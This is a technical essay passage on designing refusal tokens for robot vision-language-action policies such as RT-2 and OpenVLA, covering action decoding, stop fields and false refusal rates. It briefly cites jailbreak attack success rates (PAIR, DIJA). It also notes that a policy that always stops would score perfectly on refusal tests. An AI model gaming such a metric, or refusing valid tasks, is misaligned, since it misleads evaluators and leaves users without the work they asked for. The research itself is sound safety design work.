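A program could construct a "terminate" label from other information in the files, because each step in the TensorFlow format has a flag for whether it is the last of its episode. The label would mean only that the recording ended there, which can happen because the robot finished, the operator gave up or time ran out. A policy trained on such labels would learn to stop in all of these situations without distinguishing them, so the labels are a poor basis for a token that is supposed to have one meaning.

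Leaving the labels out causes a different problem. When a robot does not use one of the seven movement dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues fill it with zeros for training, but they don't describe how they handled missing termination labels. If they filled them with "continue", the final images of those episodes would teach the model to carry on after finishing. If two datasets of equal size looked alike and only one had termination labels, the best the model could do on a finished task would be to give "terminate" a probability of 0.5. Real datasets show different robots and rooms, so the model would more likely stop reliably on some robots and never on others.

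RT-X offers some reason to think that refusal could transfer from one robot to another. O'Neill and colleagues tested Google's robot on skills that were absent from its own data but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded on a different arm. RT-2 succeeded in 27.3% of these trials and RT-2-X in 75.8%. When they removed Bridge from the training mixture, RT-2-X's rate fell to 42.8%, so much of the gain came from the other robot's demonstrations. Refusal examples might also transfer, in which case they would not have to be recorded on every robot. However, the skills tested were all movements, and O'Neill and colleagues did not examine whether a robot can learn when to stop from another robot's data.

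### What training on web data preserves

Brohan and colleagues kept training RT-2 on images and text from the web while they taught it to control a robot, so that it wouldn't forget what it had learned in pretraining. They call this method co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about 50% of the training mixture for the PaLI-X version and 66% for the PaLM-E version. Pretraining knowledge matters for a refusal token because the model has to recognize a hazard before it can decline to create one.

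The measured benefit depends on the model and the data. The table gives average success rates in percent with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments.

| Model | Robot data only | Robot and web data |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 5 billion parameters | 42 | 44 |
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | 52 | 63 |
| RT-2-X, 5 billion parameters | 47 | 52 |

On the skills from other robots' data, the small RT-2-X model did slightly better without the web data, at 48.7% against 44.4%. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with and without web data performs similarly in their setting, and attribute this to the greater variety of their robot data. The clearest gain from co-fine-tuning is therefore the 11 points for the largest RT-2 model. Pretraining matters far more, since a 5-billion-parameter RT-2 trained from scratch averaged 9%, and the corresponding RT-2-X model 1%.

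The knowledge RT-2 retains from pretraining can guide the arm. Brohan and colleagues gave the robot instructions that depend on concepts absent from its demonstrations, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift or picking a healthy drink. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of these trials, compared with 17% for RT-1. A model that can pick out a healthy drink may well also represent that a knife is dangerous for a baby.

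But in all of these tests, the concept only had to determine where the arm should go. The published test instructions all call for movement, and none is a task the robot should decline. The results therefore show that web knowledge can influence the seven movement slots, but not whether it can influence the first. Brohan and colleagues also don't report how often RT-2 used "terminate", or whether it did so at the right time.

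Brohan and colleagues trained a smaller version of RT-2, with 3 billion parameters, for a simulated tabletop on which an arm pushes blocks. Each action is two whole numbers from −10 to 10, with no terminate field, so something outside the action string has to end the episode. The model still succeeded in 90% of tasks. Separately from choosing actions, it also learned to answer questions about the recordings, such as whether the robot had completed the instruction.

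A developer could treat refusal the same way by asking the model, before requesting the first action, whether the robot should carry out the instruction. This would take one extra query per episode. The model could answer in words, because RT-2's output constraint applies only when the model is prompted for an action.

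## OpenVLA (2024): seven movement tokens and no stop token

In 2024, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions released the weights and training code of OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters. RT-2 is closed, so OpenVLA is a natural starting point for anyone who wants to add a refusal token to a large VLA and test it. OpenVLA's action string has seven slots: three displacements of the gripper, three rotations, and the gripper's state. It has no output that ends the episode, unlike RT-1 and RT-2.

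OpenVLA did well in standard tests even though it has no stop token to signal that it has finished a task. In 170 trials on a small WidowX arm, *OpenVLA* reports a success rate of 70.6%, compared with 50.6% for RT-2-X. In 60 trials on Google's robot, the rates were 85.0% and 78.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models differ in too many ways for these results to isolate the effect of the stop token.

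### Seven numbers in place of rare tokens

OpenVLA's language model is Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its tokenizer reserves only 100 tokens for new purposes, too few for 256 bins. OpenVLA therefore overwrites the 256 tokens that occur least often in text, as Google had done with PaLM-E. In Llama's vocabulary, these are the last 256, numbered 31744 to 31999.

The bins cover the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each movement component. The extremes would be poor endpoints because outliers would widen the bins. The largest sideways displacement in RT-1's data is 22.09, about eight times the largest vertical one, according to a statistics file on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. If the range included that value, each sideways bin would be at least 0.086 wide, or 8.6 cm if the unit is meters.

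During training, OpenVLA receives one camera image and an instruction and predicts the seven movement tokens. The cross-entropy loss covers only those seven tokens, not the words of the instruction. The developers made 27 passes through the data, far more than is usual for language models. They had found that performance on real robots kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of the training tokens correctly.

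The released decoding code, Hugging Face's *openvla-7b / modeling_prismatic.py*, subtracts each token's number from 32,000 to find its bin number. It places 256 edges between −1 and 1, takes the 255 midpoints as bin centers, and rescales the selected center to the range of the robot's data. If the bin number is too high or too low, the code replaces it with the nearest valid one. The table shows the result for a forward slot with an illustrative range of −20 to 30 mm.

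| Token number | Kind of token | Decoded movement |
|---|---|---|
| 31999 | Lowest bin | −19.90 mm |
| 31898 | Bin just below zero | −0.10 mm |
| 31897 | Bin just above zero | 0.10 mm |
| 31872 | Middle bin | 5.00 mm |
| 31745 and 31744 | Highest bin | 29.90 mm |
| 0 to 31743 | Words and other text | 29.90 mm |
| 32000 and above | Tokens beyond the original vocabulary | −19.90 mm |

### Where the termination field went

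RT-1's public data has thirteen numbers per step, three of them for termination. In the statistics file on Hugging Face, the same data has seven numbers per step, six for the gripper's motion and one for its state. The conversion to OpenVLA's format removed the base movements and the termination field.

RT-1's data makes up 12.7% of OpenVLA's training mixture. Berkeley UR5 and Jaco Play, which also came with termination fields, add 1.2% and 0.4%. At least 14% of the mixture therefore had stop labels that were left out of training. The developers wanted all datasets to share one output format, so they kept only those in which a single arm moves its gripper. These datasets all had the same seven movement numbers, but their termination fields came in several formats or were missing. Dropping the field was probably the easiest way to make the data uniform.

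The released code has no stop output either. Its action-prediction function uses the language model to generate one token per movement component, converts the tokens into numbers and returns them to the calling program. None of these numbers can signal that the robot has finished or is declining.

Something outside the policy therefore has to end each episode, such as a step limit, a simulator's success check or a person. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hochedel and Lalonde, 2026) is an experimental study of OpenVLA on a UR5e industrial arm. The robot's computer sends images to a server, which returns only the next movement, and the computer carries it out while a person supervises with the arm's handheld control panel.

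The choice of when to end an episode can affect the score. In one of OpenVLA's tests, the robot has to turn a pot upright, and it gets full credit only if it has released the pot by the end of the episode. The policy keeps issuing movements after a success, so it may disturb the pot again if the person running the test waits too long to end the episode. The demonstrations show little of what to do after a success because they end when the task is complete.

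Without a stop field, OpenVLA has no stop decision that a refusal token could build on. RT-1 and RT-2 learned an output that ends the episode, although they learned to use it only for success. An OpenVLA developer would have to add such an output, train the model to use it, and write the software that responds to it.

### A refusal in words becomes a large movement

RT-2's software prevents the model from answering a robot instruction in words. OpenVLA's released code has no such constraint, so the model could in principle produce the word "No" in the first slot, but the code would treat it as an action token. As the table shows, every ordinary text token decodes to the highest bin, so "No" would move the gripper forward by almost the largest amount the range allows. If the model produced ordinary text tokens in all seven slots, all seven components would be near their upper limits.

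Llama's end-of-text token, the language model's usual signal for stopping, would have the same effect. With the software's default settings, the model stops generating as soon as it produces this token. The decoding code then treats the last seven tokens of the whole sequence as the action. If the model produced the end-of-text token first, the other six would come from the prompt. All seven would decode to the highest bin, and the robot would make a large movement.

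These cases should be rare, because training lowers the scores of words after a robot prompt. They matter more to a developer who adds a refusal token. The unchanged code will decode the new token as a large negative movement if it comes after the original 32,000 tokens, or as a large positive movement if it replaces an ordinary text token. Either way, the robot would make a large movement whenever the policy refused, even if the policy had learned to refuse perfectly.

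A short check before the conversion fixes this. If the first token is the refusal token, the program ends the episode and sends nothing to the arm. The check has to be in place before anyone runs the trained policy on a robot.

OpenVLA may also have lost some of the knowledge it would need to recognize a dangerous instruction. Its developers trained it only on robot data, while Google continued to train RT-2 on web data as well. *OpenVLA* attributes RT-2-X's better results on tasks with unfamiliar objects and concepts to this difference. On the WidowX arm, however, RT-2-X scored 15.5 out of 40 on those tasks and OpenVLA scored 14.5, a difference of one trial. This is weak evidence that OpenVLA lost knowledge, and none of the tasks required the robot to recognize a hazard.

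### Movement strings that could carry another meaning

With the released code, every string of seven action tokens decodes to a command for the arm, so no string is available to signal refusal. But almost all of the 256⁷ (about 7 × 10¹⁶) possible strings are absent from the 970,000 episodes OpenVLA was trained on. A developer willing to change the code could choose an absent string that makes no sense as a movement, train the model to produce it for harmful instructions, and have the software intercept it.

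Such a code would be fragile because the model would have to produce all seven tokens correctly. If the system sampled tokens and the right one had a probability of 0.99 in each slot, the model would produce the complete code 93% of the time. In the other 7% of cases, the software would not recognize the string, and the arm would carry out most of a senseless movement.

The gripper slot is more promising because about half of its tokens seem unused. The code assigns each slot's tokens to values between −1 and 1, but according to PyTorch's documentation, the gripper is usually exempt from the rescaling that fits the other components to this range. In Austin BUDS, a small dataset in OpenVLA's training mixture, the dataset statistics on Hugging Face list gripper values from 0 to 1 without rescaling. Demonstrations in this format never produce the 127 tokens that stand for negative values. One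 of these tokens could mean "I decline" without replacing any demonstrated movement.

The drawback is that the gripper token comes last, so OpenVLA would have to produce six movement tokens before it could refuse. The refusal examples in training would also need tokens in those six slots. The current software would treat the refusal token as an ordinary gripper command, so it would need a check here as well.

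The robot in Austin BUDS never rotates its gripper, so the upper and lower limits of all three rotation slots are zero, and every token in those slots decodes to no rotation. A developer could give these tokens any other meaning without affecting the arm. But on most other robots the same tokens would turn the gripper, so a refusal signal that used them would not transfer.

### Zero is not always among the bins

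A policy without a stop token can still try to decline by holding still, which requires a command for zero movement. OpenVLA's 255 bin centers include exactly zero when the range is symmetric, as in −50 to 50 mm. But the range comes from percentiles of real data, which are rarely symmetric because robots reach forward more than backward or lower objects more than they lift them.

For a range from lo to hi, the width of a bin and the position of zero, counted in bins from the lower limit, are

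w = (hi − lo) / 255

z = −lo / w

Zero is a bin center only if z ends in .5. Otherwise, the closest available command is off by up to half a bin. For a range of −0.02 to 0.03 m, the calculation is:

w = 50 mm / 255 = 0.196 mm

z = 20 mm / 0.196 mm = 102

Here z is a whole number, so zero falls exactly on the border between two bins, which is the worst case. The two nearest commands are −0.098 mm and 0.098 mm, and a policy that tries to hold has to choose one of them at every step. If it always chooses the same one, the arm moves

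300 × 0.098 mm = 29.4 mm

in 300 steps. That is about 3 cm in one minute at five steps per second, enough to push a cup off the edge of a table.

This figure assumes that the error always has the same sign and that the arm carries out each tiny displacement exactly. The first assumption is plausible at the start, because OpenVLA's only image input is the current frame, and two nearly identical images will usually lead to the same token. After a centimeter of drift, the image has changed, and the policy might switch to the other bin and move the arm back. As for the second assumption, errors accumulate if the controller adds each command to the previous target, but if it starts from the measured position each time, friction may absorb a 0.1 mm movement and the arm may not drift at all.

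The drift also depends on the decoding rule. With 256 equal bins instead of 255, zero would be 102.4 bins above the lower limit and the center of its bin would be at 102.5, so the error would be 0.02 mm per step, or about 6 mm after 300 steps. An estimate based on the general description of "256 bins" can therefore be wrong by a factor of five.

The table applies the calculation to real ranges for the three position slots of an OpenVLA-type model on Hugging Face. Its values are in the units of the file that lists the ranges.

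| Slot | Range | Position of zero (z) | Decoded value for zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −0.745 to 0.938 | 112.95 | −0.0030 |
| y | −0.662 to 0.876 | 109.73 | −0.0014 |
| z | −0.938 to 0.932 | 127.87 | −0.0027 |

None of the three slots can represent zero exactly, and all three errors are negative, so they would not cancel out between slots. The errors are small, however, and after 300 steps the error in the x direction would total about 0.90, slightly less than one full-size step. Whether that is dangerous depends on how far the robot moves in a full-size step and what is next to the gripper.

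A developer can remove the rounding error by choosing symmetric limits. Widening the range in the example to −0.03 to 0.03 m makes zero a bin center but also makes each bin 20% wider. The developer would have to do this before training, because the limits determine what every token means. Drift is therefore a reason to check an existing model's bins, but it does not rule out holding as a way to decline.

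### Seven slots have to agree

To hold still, OpenVLA must also produce the right seven tokens at every step, whereas a stop token would have to appear only once. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained OpenVLA further by trial and error in simulation. They calculate the probability of an action by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, as in the formula for RT-2's string. If OpenVLA samples its tokens and each of the seven for a hold has a probability of 0.99, it would hold completely in 93% of steps and move unintentionally in at least one component in about 20 of every 300. A stop token with a probability of 0.99 would end the episode at the first step 99% of the time.

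Taking the most probable token in each slot avoids this randomness, but a single slot can still be wrong. For example, if the gripper already holds a knife and the instruction is to drop it into a baby's crib, the policy might output "no movement" in all six motion slots but "open" in the gripper slot, so the arm would stay still and the knife would fall.

The gripper adds another complication because its token specifies a state, such as open or closed, rather than a change, so no single string means "hold" in every situation. To hold, OpenVLA must output the token that matches the gripper's current state, which it has to infer from one camera image because it receives no measurement of the gripper's position.

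OpenVLA can learn to hold still even without a stop token, as its developers discovered by accident. In the original version of the Bridge data, the first recorded action of every demonstration was all zeros. Models trained on this data often predicted zeros and froze. OpenVLA bases each action on the current image alone, so when the arm doesn't move, the next image is almost the same and the model tends to predict zeros again. Removing the first step of each demonstration prevented most of the freezing.

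RT-2-X was trained on the uncleaned data and had the same problem. OpenVLA's developers couldn't retrain it, so in the Bridge tests they always used its second most likely action, as Google's researchers had done. This improved RT-2-X's results, but if a policy refused by holding still, the same workaround would replace the refusal with a movement.

Later users of OpenVLA also deleted idle steps. Liu and colleagues found that the model often got stuck after training on demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that calculates paths for the arm. They discarded every action whose displacement and rotation were both below a threshold, which removed about a third of the data and greatly reduced the problem. OpenVLA's developers removed idle steps from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and also discarded the 307 of its 2,000 demonstrations that did not complete the task when replayed.

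This cleaning makes sense for a policy that should always act, but it means the usual recipe for training OpenVLA removes most examples of holding still, the only way the unmodified model could decline an instruction. Restoring the idle steps would teach the model to freeze during ordinary tasks, because the pauses came from those tasks. To teach refusal, the training data would have to pair holding still with instructions that the robot should decline. Even then, an observer could not tell a refusal from the freezing that the developers had tried to eliminate.

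### The order of the bins

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the bins, so it treats a near miss the same as a large one. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (Shin, 2026) measured how often OpenVLA's predictions are close but not exact. On scripted robot runs from the Bridge collection, OpenVLA chose the exact recorded token 6.62% of the time and came within five bins, or about 2% of the range, 40.76% of the time. About a third of its predictions were therefore close to the recorded movement but wrong under the loss.

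Further training with more varied instructions lowered the exact matches to 5.09% and raised the near matches to 42.47%. The changes are small, and the study used only 100 runs, all from a partly random program whose actions are hard for any model to predict. Still, the two measures moved in opposite directions, so a better score on exact tokens does not guarantee better movements.

Hochedel and Lalonde also count the cross-entropy loss among OpenVLA's limitations, since it comes from language modeling and may not suit continuous control. They describe a successor, OpenVLA-OFT, that predicts the seven values as continuous numbers and is trained to reduce their distance from the demonstrated values. Other successors keep discrete tokens but replace the fixed bins. *ActionCodec* (2026) classes fixed binning as a "heuristic" method.

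Cross-entropy ignores the order of the movement tokens, which is an advantage for training a refusal token because no movement is close to a refusal. The loss can therefore train the token without assuming that it resembles any movement. A model that predicts continuous movements could use the same loss for a separate refusal output.

Adding a refusal token to OpenVLA's first movement slot would cause a different problem. Refusal would compete with each movement bin separately, as it would if RT-2's stop field came last. Suppose the policy gives refusal a probability of 0.10 and spreads the remaining 0.90 evenly over 11 neighboring bins, so that each has about 0.08. If the system takes the most probable token, the robot refuses, even though the total probability of movement is nine times that of refusal.

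False refusals of this kind would be most common when the policy is uncertain about how far to move, even if it is certain about the instruction. A developer could avoid them by putting a separate stop slot first, as in RT-2, but the policy would then have to generate eight tokens per action instead of seven. Alternatively, the software could add up the probabilities of all the movement bins and refuse only if the refusal token's probability exceeds their total. This would require no additional token.

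Llama's 100 reserved tokens are too few for the 256 bins but more than enough for a single refusal token or separate tokens for harmful and impossible instructions. The developer would have to include the new tokens in the loss, which otherwise counts only the movement tokens.

The training itself need not take much computing. The original run took 64 high-end processors 14 days, but OpenVLA also reports adapting the model to new tasks on a single processor in 10 to 15 hours. This was done with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, equal to 1.4% of the model's parameters. In 33 trials per method, LoRA worked about as well as retraining the whole model, with a success rate of 68.2% compared with 69.7%. The model was learning new movements in these tests, so the results do not show how many examples it would need to learn when to decline.

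## Refusal tokens in language models (2024) and how they could carry over to action strings

A developer who wants to add a refusal token to OpenVLA can borrow a method that researchers have already tried in chat models. In 2024, Jain and colleagues put a special token in front of every response in a language model's training data, "refuse" if the response declined the request and "respond" if it did not. The model learned to produce the token first and then an answer that fits it, so the first token shows whether a refusal is coming before the model writes it.

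### A threshold that developers can change after training

The probability of "refuse" also gives developers a setting to adjust. For a request x, the system reads off that probability and compares it with a threshold T:

refuse if p(refuse | x) > T, otherwise respond

Suppose three requests give "refuse" probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.02. With T at 0.5, the system refuses only the first, and lowering T to 0.2 makes it refuse the second too. Changing T requires no retraining. Testing many thresholds also takes little compute, as Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) point out in *Do Stop Me Now*, because one forward pass per request gives the probability and the model does not have to write out its answers. The saving would be larger on a robot, because a developer could show the policy a few hundred first images with valid and harmful instructions, record the probabilities, and choose T before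 the arm moves.

The threshold does not have to be 0.5. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models to produce a warning token. They had to set the threshold separately for each model, at 0.001 for two and 0.01 for the third. They note that developers can instead add a constant b to the token's score before the softmax, which multiplies its odds by eᵇ. A threshold of 0.001 has the same effect as adding 6.9 to the score and then requiring a probability above 0.5.

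Unlike "refuse", the warning token can appear anywhere in an answer. Xhonneux and colleagues took harmful answers, picked a position in each, usually an early one, and trained the model to predict the warning token at the positions leading up to it. Two further loss terms penalized other changes to the model's output, after the warning and on harmless requests. In a robot, Jain and colleagues' method would correspond to refusing at the first step of an episode, and the warning token would allow refusal at any step. A policy trained only on refusals paired with untouched scenes is unlikely to refuse halfway through a task.

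### Contrast examples and categories of refusal

Jain and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on data that included about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples, which are harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Without these examples, a model can lower its loss by learning to refuse requests that contain words like "kill". A robot policy could make the same mistake with "knife", so its training data would need to include instructions to hand a knife to a cook, which it should follow, as well as instructions to hand one to a baby, which it should refuse.

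Chen and colleagues put a vision-language model in front of a VLA to allow or refuse each planned action. The smaller of the two models they tested refused 30.4% of safe scenes when it saw only text. When it also saw the image, it refused 15.0% of safe scenes, but the share of unsafe scenes it missed rose from zero to 13.3%.

Training on refusals alone has a similar drawback in chat models. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested the model LLaDA on 70 long prompts that look harmful but are safe. It answered 55.7% of them before extra safety training and 25.7% after fine-tuning on refusals. After training with their own method, which mixes in safe answers, it answered 47.1%. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the added safe answers may not explain the whole gap.

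Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate token for each category of refusal, so that developers could set a threshold for each. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined a Llama 3 model trained this way and found that each category had its own direction in the model's activations. By adding or subtracting these directions, they increased refusals of harmful prompts and reduced false refusals.

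Other results suggest that categories may matter less for the decision to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derived directions for 11 refusal categories in models without refusal tokens. Steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between correct and false refusals, but the refusals differed in style, such as whether the model cited its own limitations or gave no reason. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) likewise reports an intervention that changed the wording of Gemma-2-9B's refusals without stopping them.

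A robot's refusal token has no style, so separate categories are worthwhile only if the system responds to them differently. For example, it could ask for another object when an instruction is impossible and alert a supervisor when it is harmful. With separate categories, the software should add up their probabilities before applying the threshold. If "harmful", "impossible" and "unclear" each have a probability of 0.2, none exceeds a threshold of 0.5, but their total of 0.6 does. The most probable category can then supply the reason for the refusal.

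### An answer-or-abstain token in vision-language models

The vision-language models behind most VLAs often answer questions that they can recognize as unanswerable when prompted to check. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, collected 1,852 questions about photographs, half of which cannot be answered from the photograph. When asked the questions directly, eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average. When a prompt asked them to judge whether each question was answerable, they recognized 78.0% of the unanswerable ones but also rejected about 23% of the answerable ones.

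He and Chen found that a model's internal activations can indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it. In one 3-billion-parameter model, a simple score computed from a late layer separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 90%. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, so guessing gives 50%.

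Rep2Act trains the model to begin its output with a token for "answerable" (A) or "unanswerable" (U), followed by its reasoning and answer. The system averages two estimates of the probability of A, one from a small classifier that reads the model's internal layers and one from the model's own token scores. It inserts A if the average is at least 0.5 and U otherwise.

Rep2Act adds two losses to the usual training. The margin loss acts on the scores v of the two tokens:

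max(0, γ − s · (v_A − v_U))

where s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. The loss falls to zero only when the correct token's score leads by at least γ. Cross-entropy also rewards a lead, but the margin loss sets a minimum. The route-contrastive loss compares how probable the correct reasoning and answer are after the right token and after the wrong one, and penalizes the model if the difference is too small. The table shows the effect of each on the 3-billion-parameter model, in percent, over 300 test questions.

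| Extra losses | Correct choice to answer or abstain | Response agrees with the token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 95.7 |
| Margin | 78.3 | 89.0 |
| Route-contrastive | 78.0 | 99.7 |
| Both | 86.3 | 99.3 |

The margin loss alone improved the decisions but left 11% of responses in conflict with their token. A robot does not need the route-contrastive loss to prevent these conflicts, because its software can end the episode as soon as the refusal token appears. The margin loss could carry over directly to a choice between "continue" and "refuse".

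The gains were much smaller on two unfamiliar collections of unanswerable questions, where the 3-billion-parameter model classified 54.2% and 55.4% correctly, with AUROC values of 57% and 58%. These results were mostly better than those of competing methods at that size, but only slightly better than guessing. A robot policy trained to refuse one set of hazards could similarly fail on a different kind of hazard, so a good score on held-out examples from the same dataset is weak evidence that the policy will be safe in a new kitchen.

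### Three ways to put a refusal in an action string

A developer could signal refusal by reusing "terminate", adding a refusal value to the termination slot, or adding a new token to the vocabulary. Researchers have trained a separate rejection token in a robot system called RationalVLA, but no published robot trial seems to compare these three designs. The case for each rests on analysis and results from language models.

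| | Reuse "terminate" | Refusal value in the termination slot | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Unchanged | Unchanged if the slot has spare values, as in RT-1 | One reserved or overwritten token |
| Loss | "Terminate" becomes the correct answer for refusals as well as finished tasks | The slot has one more possible answer | The loss must include the position of the new token |
| Decoding | Unchanged | Output constraint must allow the value, and software must end the episode | Output constraint must allow the token, and software must catch it before converting it to movement |
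| Log entry | Same as a success | Refusal | Refusal |
| Possible in OpenVLA as released | No, it has no such output | No, it has no such slot | Yes |

#### Reusing "terminate"

This design needs only new training examples. In the closest test, Jeung and colleagues used the end-of-text token as a refusal signal in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in any order. They blanked out parts of harmful answers and trained the model to fill every blank with the end-of-text token. They compared this token with three others. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and the success rates of two attacks designed to get around safety training, all in percent.

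| Token used to refuse | MMLU | PAIR attack | DIJA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of text | 63.2 | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| Symbol never seen in training | 60.5 | 13.8 | 3.1 |
| Common word, such as "the" | 55.7 | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Rare word, such as "claim" | 55.3 | 13.8 | 1.9 |

All four tokens worked as refusals, with only small differences in attack success. The end-of-text token had a clearer advantage in general ability. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to the models having already learned to produce it often, to end a text and to fill unused space. Robot policies see "terminate" far less often in training, so this advantage may not carry over. The symbol never seen in training came second on MMLU, which is mildly encouraging for a new token.

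The main drawback of reusing "terminate" is that refusals look like successes, both to a planner and to an operator reading the log. The time of the stop only roughly indicates which occurred. A stop at the first step is probably a refusal, but the task may already have been complete, and a stop halfway through is ambiguous.

Jeung and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in their measurements. One model, Dream, seemed almost immune to two attacks when it wrote from right to left, even without their safety training, because it produced little except end-of-text tokens in that order. Similarly, a broken robot policy that always terminated immediately would get a perfect score for refusing harmful instructions.

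A model can also emit its stop token by mistake. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) describes a planner for simulated puzzles that reuses its end-of-message token to stop. After five extra rounds of training, with one stop example per task, it stopped too early in 1.3%, 1.9% and 3.2% of tests on three types of puzzle. All of the puzzles were legitimate tasks, so if the token had also meant refusal, each early stop would have looked like a false refusal.

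A shared token also has only one threshold, so lowering it to catch more harmful instructions would make the robot abandon more valid tasks just before they are finished, when the probability of "terminate" begins to rise.

#### Adding a value to the termination slot

The first slot in RT-2's action string already works much like Jain and colleagues' prefix. The "1" at the start of each string serves as the "respond" token, and the movements follow. If a spare value such as "2" meant refusal, RT-2 could use the complete scheme without lengthening the string, and the developer could set a threshold for refusal without changing the rule for deciding when a task is finished.

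Adding an extra option can change how a model answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added the answer "Unknown" to questions that a model had answered without it. On one set of logic problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash then chose "Unknown" 42.4% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 53.0%. On MMLU it chose "Unknown" only 1.4% of the time. These models saw the option in a prompt, whereas a robot policy would learn from training how often to use a refusal value. The result is still a reason to measure false refusals separately for each type of task, because a low average could hide one type that the robot usually declines.

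Refusal labels would also be very rare. In chat training, each response begins with one decision to refuse or respond. On a robot, a refused episode lasts one step, while a valid one lasts 43.4 steps on average in RT-1's public data. If one training episode in ten were a refusal, 10% of first steps would carry the refusal label, but only 0.26% of all steps would. A policy that can recognize an untouched scene would therefore learn to give refusal some probability at the start and almost none afterwards. Developers could give refusals more weight in training, but this would also raise the refusal token's probability on valid instructions, so they would have to raise the threshold for refusing too.

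#### Adding a new token

OpenVLA needs this design because it has no termination slot. The model would produce one of two reserved Llama tokens, meaning "refuse" or "continue", before the seven movement tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues also used a reserved token and trained it with LoRA, which suggests that the change doesn't require retraining the whole network.

Software that limits the output to movements would have to allow the new token, but this alone may not be enough. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested two chat models on questions about biological, chemical and computer hazards, both in open-ended form and as multiple choice, where the model answers with a letter. In the multiple-choice form, the correct letter emerged in the middle layers of the network, regardless of how often the model refused the open-ended version. The demand for a letter had evidently affected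 the computation well before the model chose a token. A prompt that asks for a robot action might have the same effect and make the refusal token improbable even when the software allows it. The remedy would be to train the refusal token with the exact prompt that the robot uses.

#### Refusing without a token

Some methods leave the action string unchanged. Kainan and Zychlinski showed that a program can detect a chat model's coming refusal without a special token. They recorded the probabilities of all possible first tokens for about 3,000 chats and classified each chat by its three nearest neighbors. This distinguished refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary answers with at least 99.4% accuracy in five models. For two commercial models that return only the 20 most probable tokens, the accuracy was 97.4% and 97.9%. The method works only if the model already refuses some requests, which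 a VLA trained only on successful demonstrations does not do.

The refusal can also sit outside the VLA, as it did with Chen and colleagues' judge. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) trains a separate language policy that rewords instructions for an unchanged VLA and can also refuse them. The log then records refusals clearly, but they depend on the outer model, not on anything the VLA has learned.

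### A robot decides again at every step

A chatbot decides whether to refuse once per request. A robot policy with a refusal token makes that decision at every control step, so it has many chances to stop a valid task by mistake. If the false refusal rate is q per step and the errors are independent, the share of valid episodes that end in a false refusal after up to n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At three steps per second, 60 steps take 20 seconds. The table also shows a one-minute task at five steps per second.

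| False refusals per step | Valid episodes ended, 60 steps | Valid episodes ended, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 3% |

To keep false refusals to 1% of 60-step episodes, a robot policy would need a false refusal rate below 0.017% per step. Respectable rates for a chatbot are far higher. With a threshold of 0.9 on the first token, one of Jeung and colleagues' models refused only 1.6% of a set of harmless prompts. At that rate, a policy making 60 independent decisions per episode would end 62% of valid episodes.

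False refusals should therefore be counted per episode, because a robot could have a very low false refusal rate per step and still hardly ever finish a task. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which monitors VLAs for signs of failure, counts a successful episode as a false positive if the alarm goes off at any point before the time limit.

Independence is a realistic assumption if the system samples its tokens, as RT-1 does. Refusing only when the probability of refusal reaches a threshold removes the false refusals caused by sampling without a downside, since a policy that gives refusal a probability of 0.01 at every step never reaches a threshold of 0.5.

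The remaining errors come from scenes that push the probability above the threshold, and they are not independent. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a red cloth that resembles a flame will probably cause the same mistake at every step. If errors always filled every step of an episode, a rate of 1% per step would end only 1% of episodes. If no episode contained more than one error, the same rate would end 60%. A developer has to run complete valid episodes to find out where a policy lies between these extremes.

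Policies that output action chunks make fewer decisions about whether to refuse. With eight actions per call, a 60-step task takes eight calls, so a 1% false refusal rate per call would end about 8% of valid episodes. But the robot could not refuse in the middle of a chunk.

### Deciding once, voting and latching

The simplest remedy is to check for refusal only at the first step, which keeps the false refusal rate per episode equal to the rate for a single decision, however long the task. Chen and colleagues' larger judge, which received both image and text, refused 13.8% of safe scenes. At that rate, a single check would reject about one valid instruction in seven, while checking at each of 60 steps would let almost no valid task finish if the errors were independent.

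The drawback is that the robot cannot respond to anything the first image does not show. A child may reach for the pan after the robot has started, or a drawer may turn out to contain medicine. Yeke and colleagues note that a robot has to consider object properties, spatial relations and constraints in its surroundings to know when to abstain, and some of these become visible only during the task.

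A developer can compromise by using a low threshold at the first step and a much higher one afterwards. If the false refusal rate is 1% at the first step and 0.01% at each of the next 59, about 1.6% of valid episodes end in a false refusal. After the first step, the robot would still be able to refuse, but only for the clearest hazards.

#### Requiring repeated votes

The software can also stop only after several refusal tokens in a row. If errors are independent and occur at 1% of steps, requiring two consecutive tokens reduces the share of 60-step episodes with a false refusal from 45% to about 0.6%. Requiring three reduces it to less than 0.01%.

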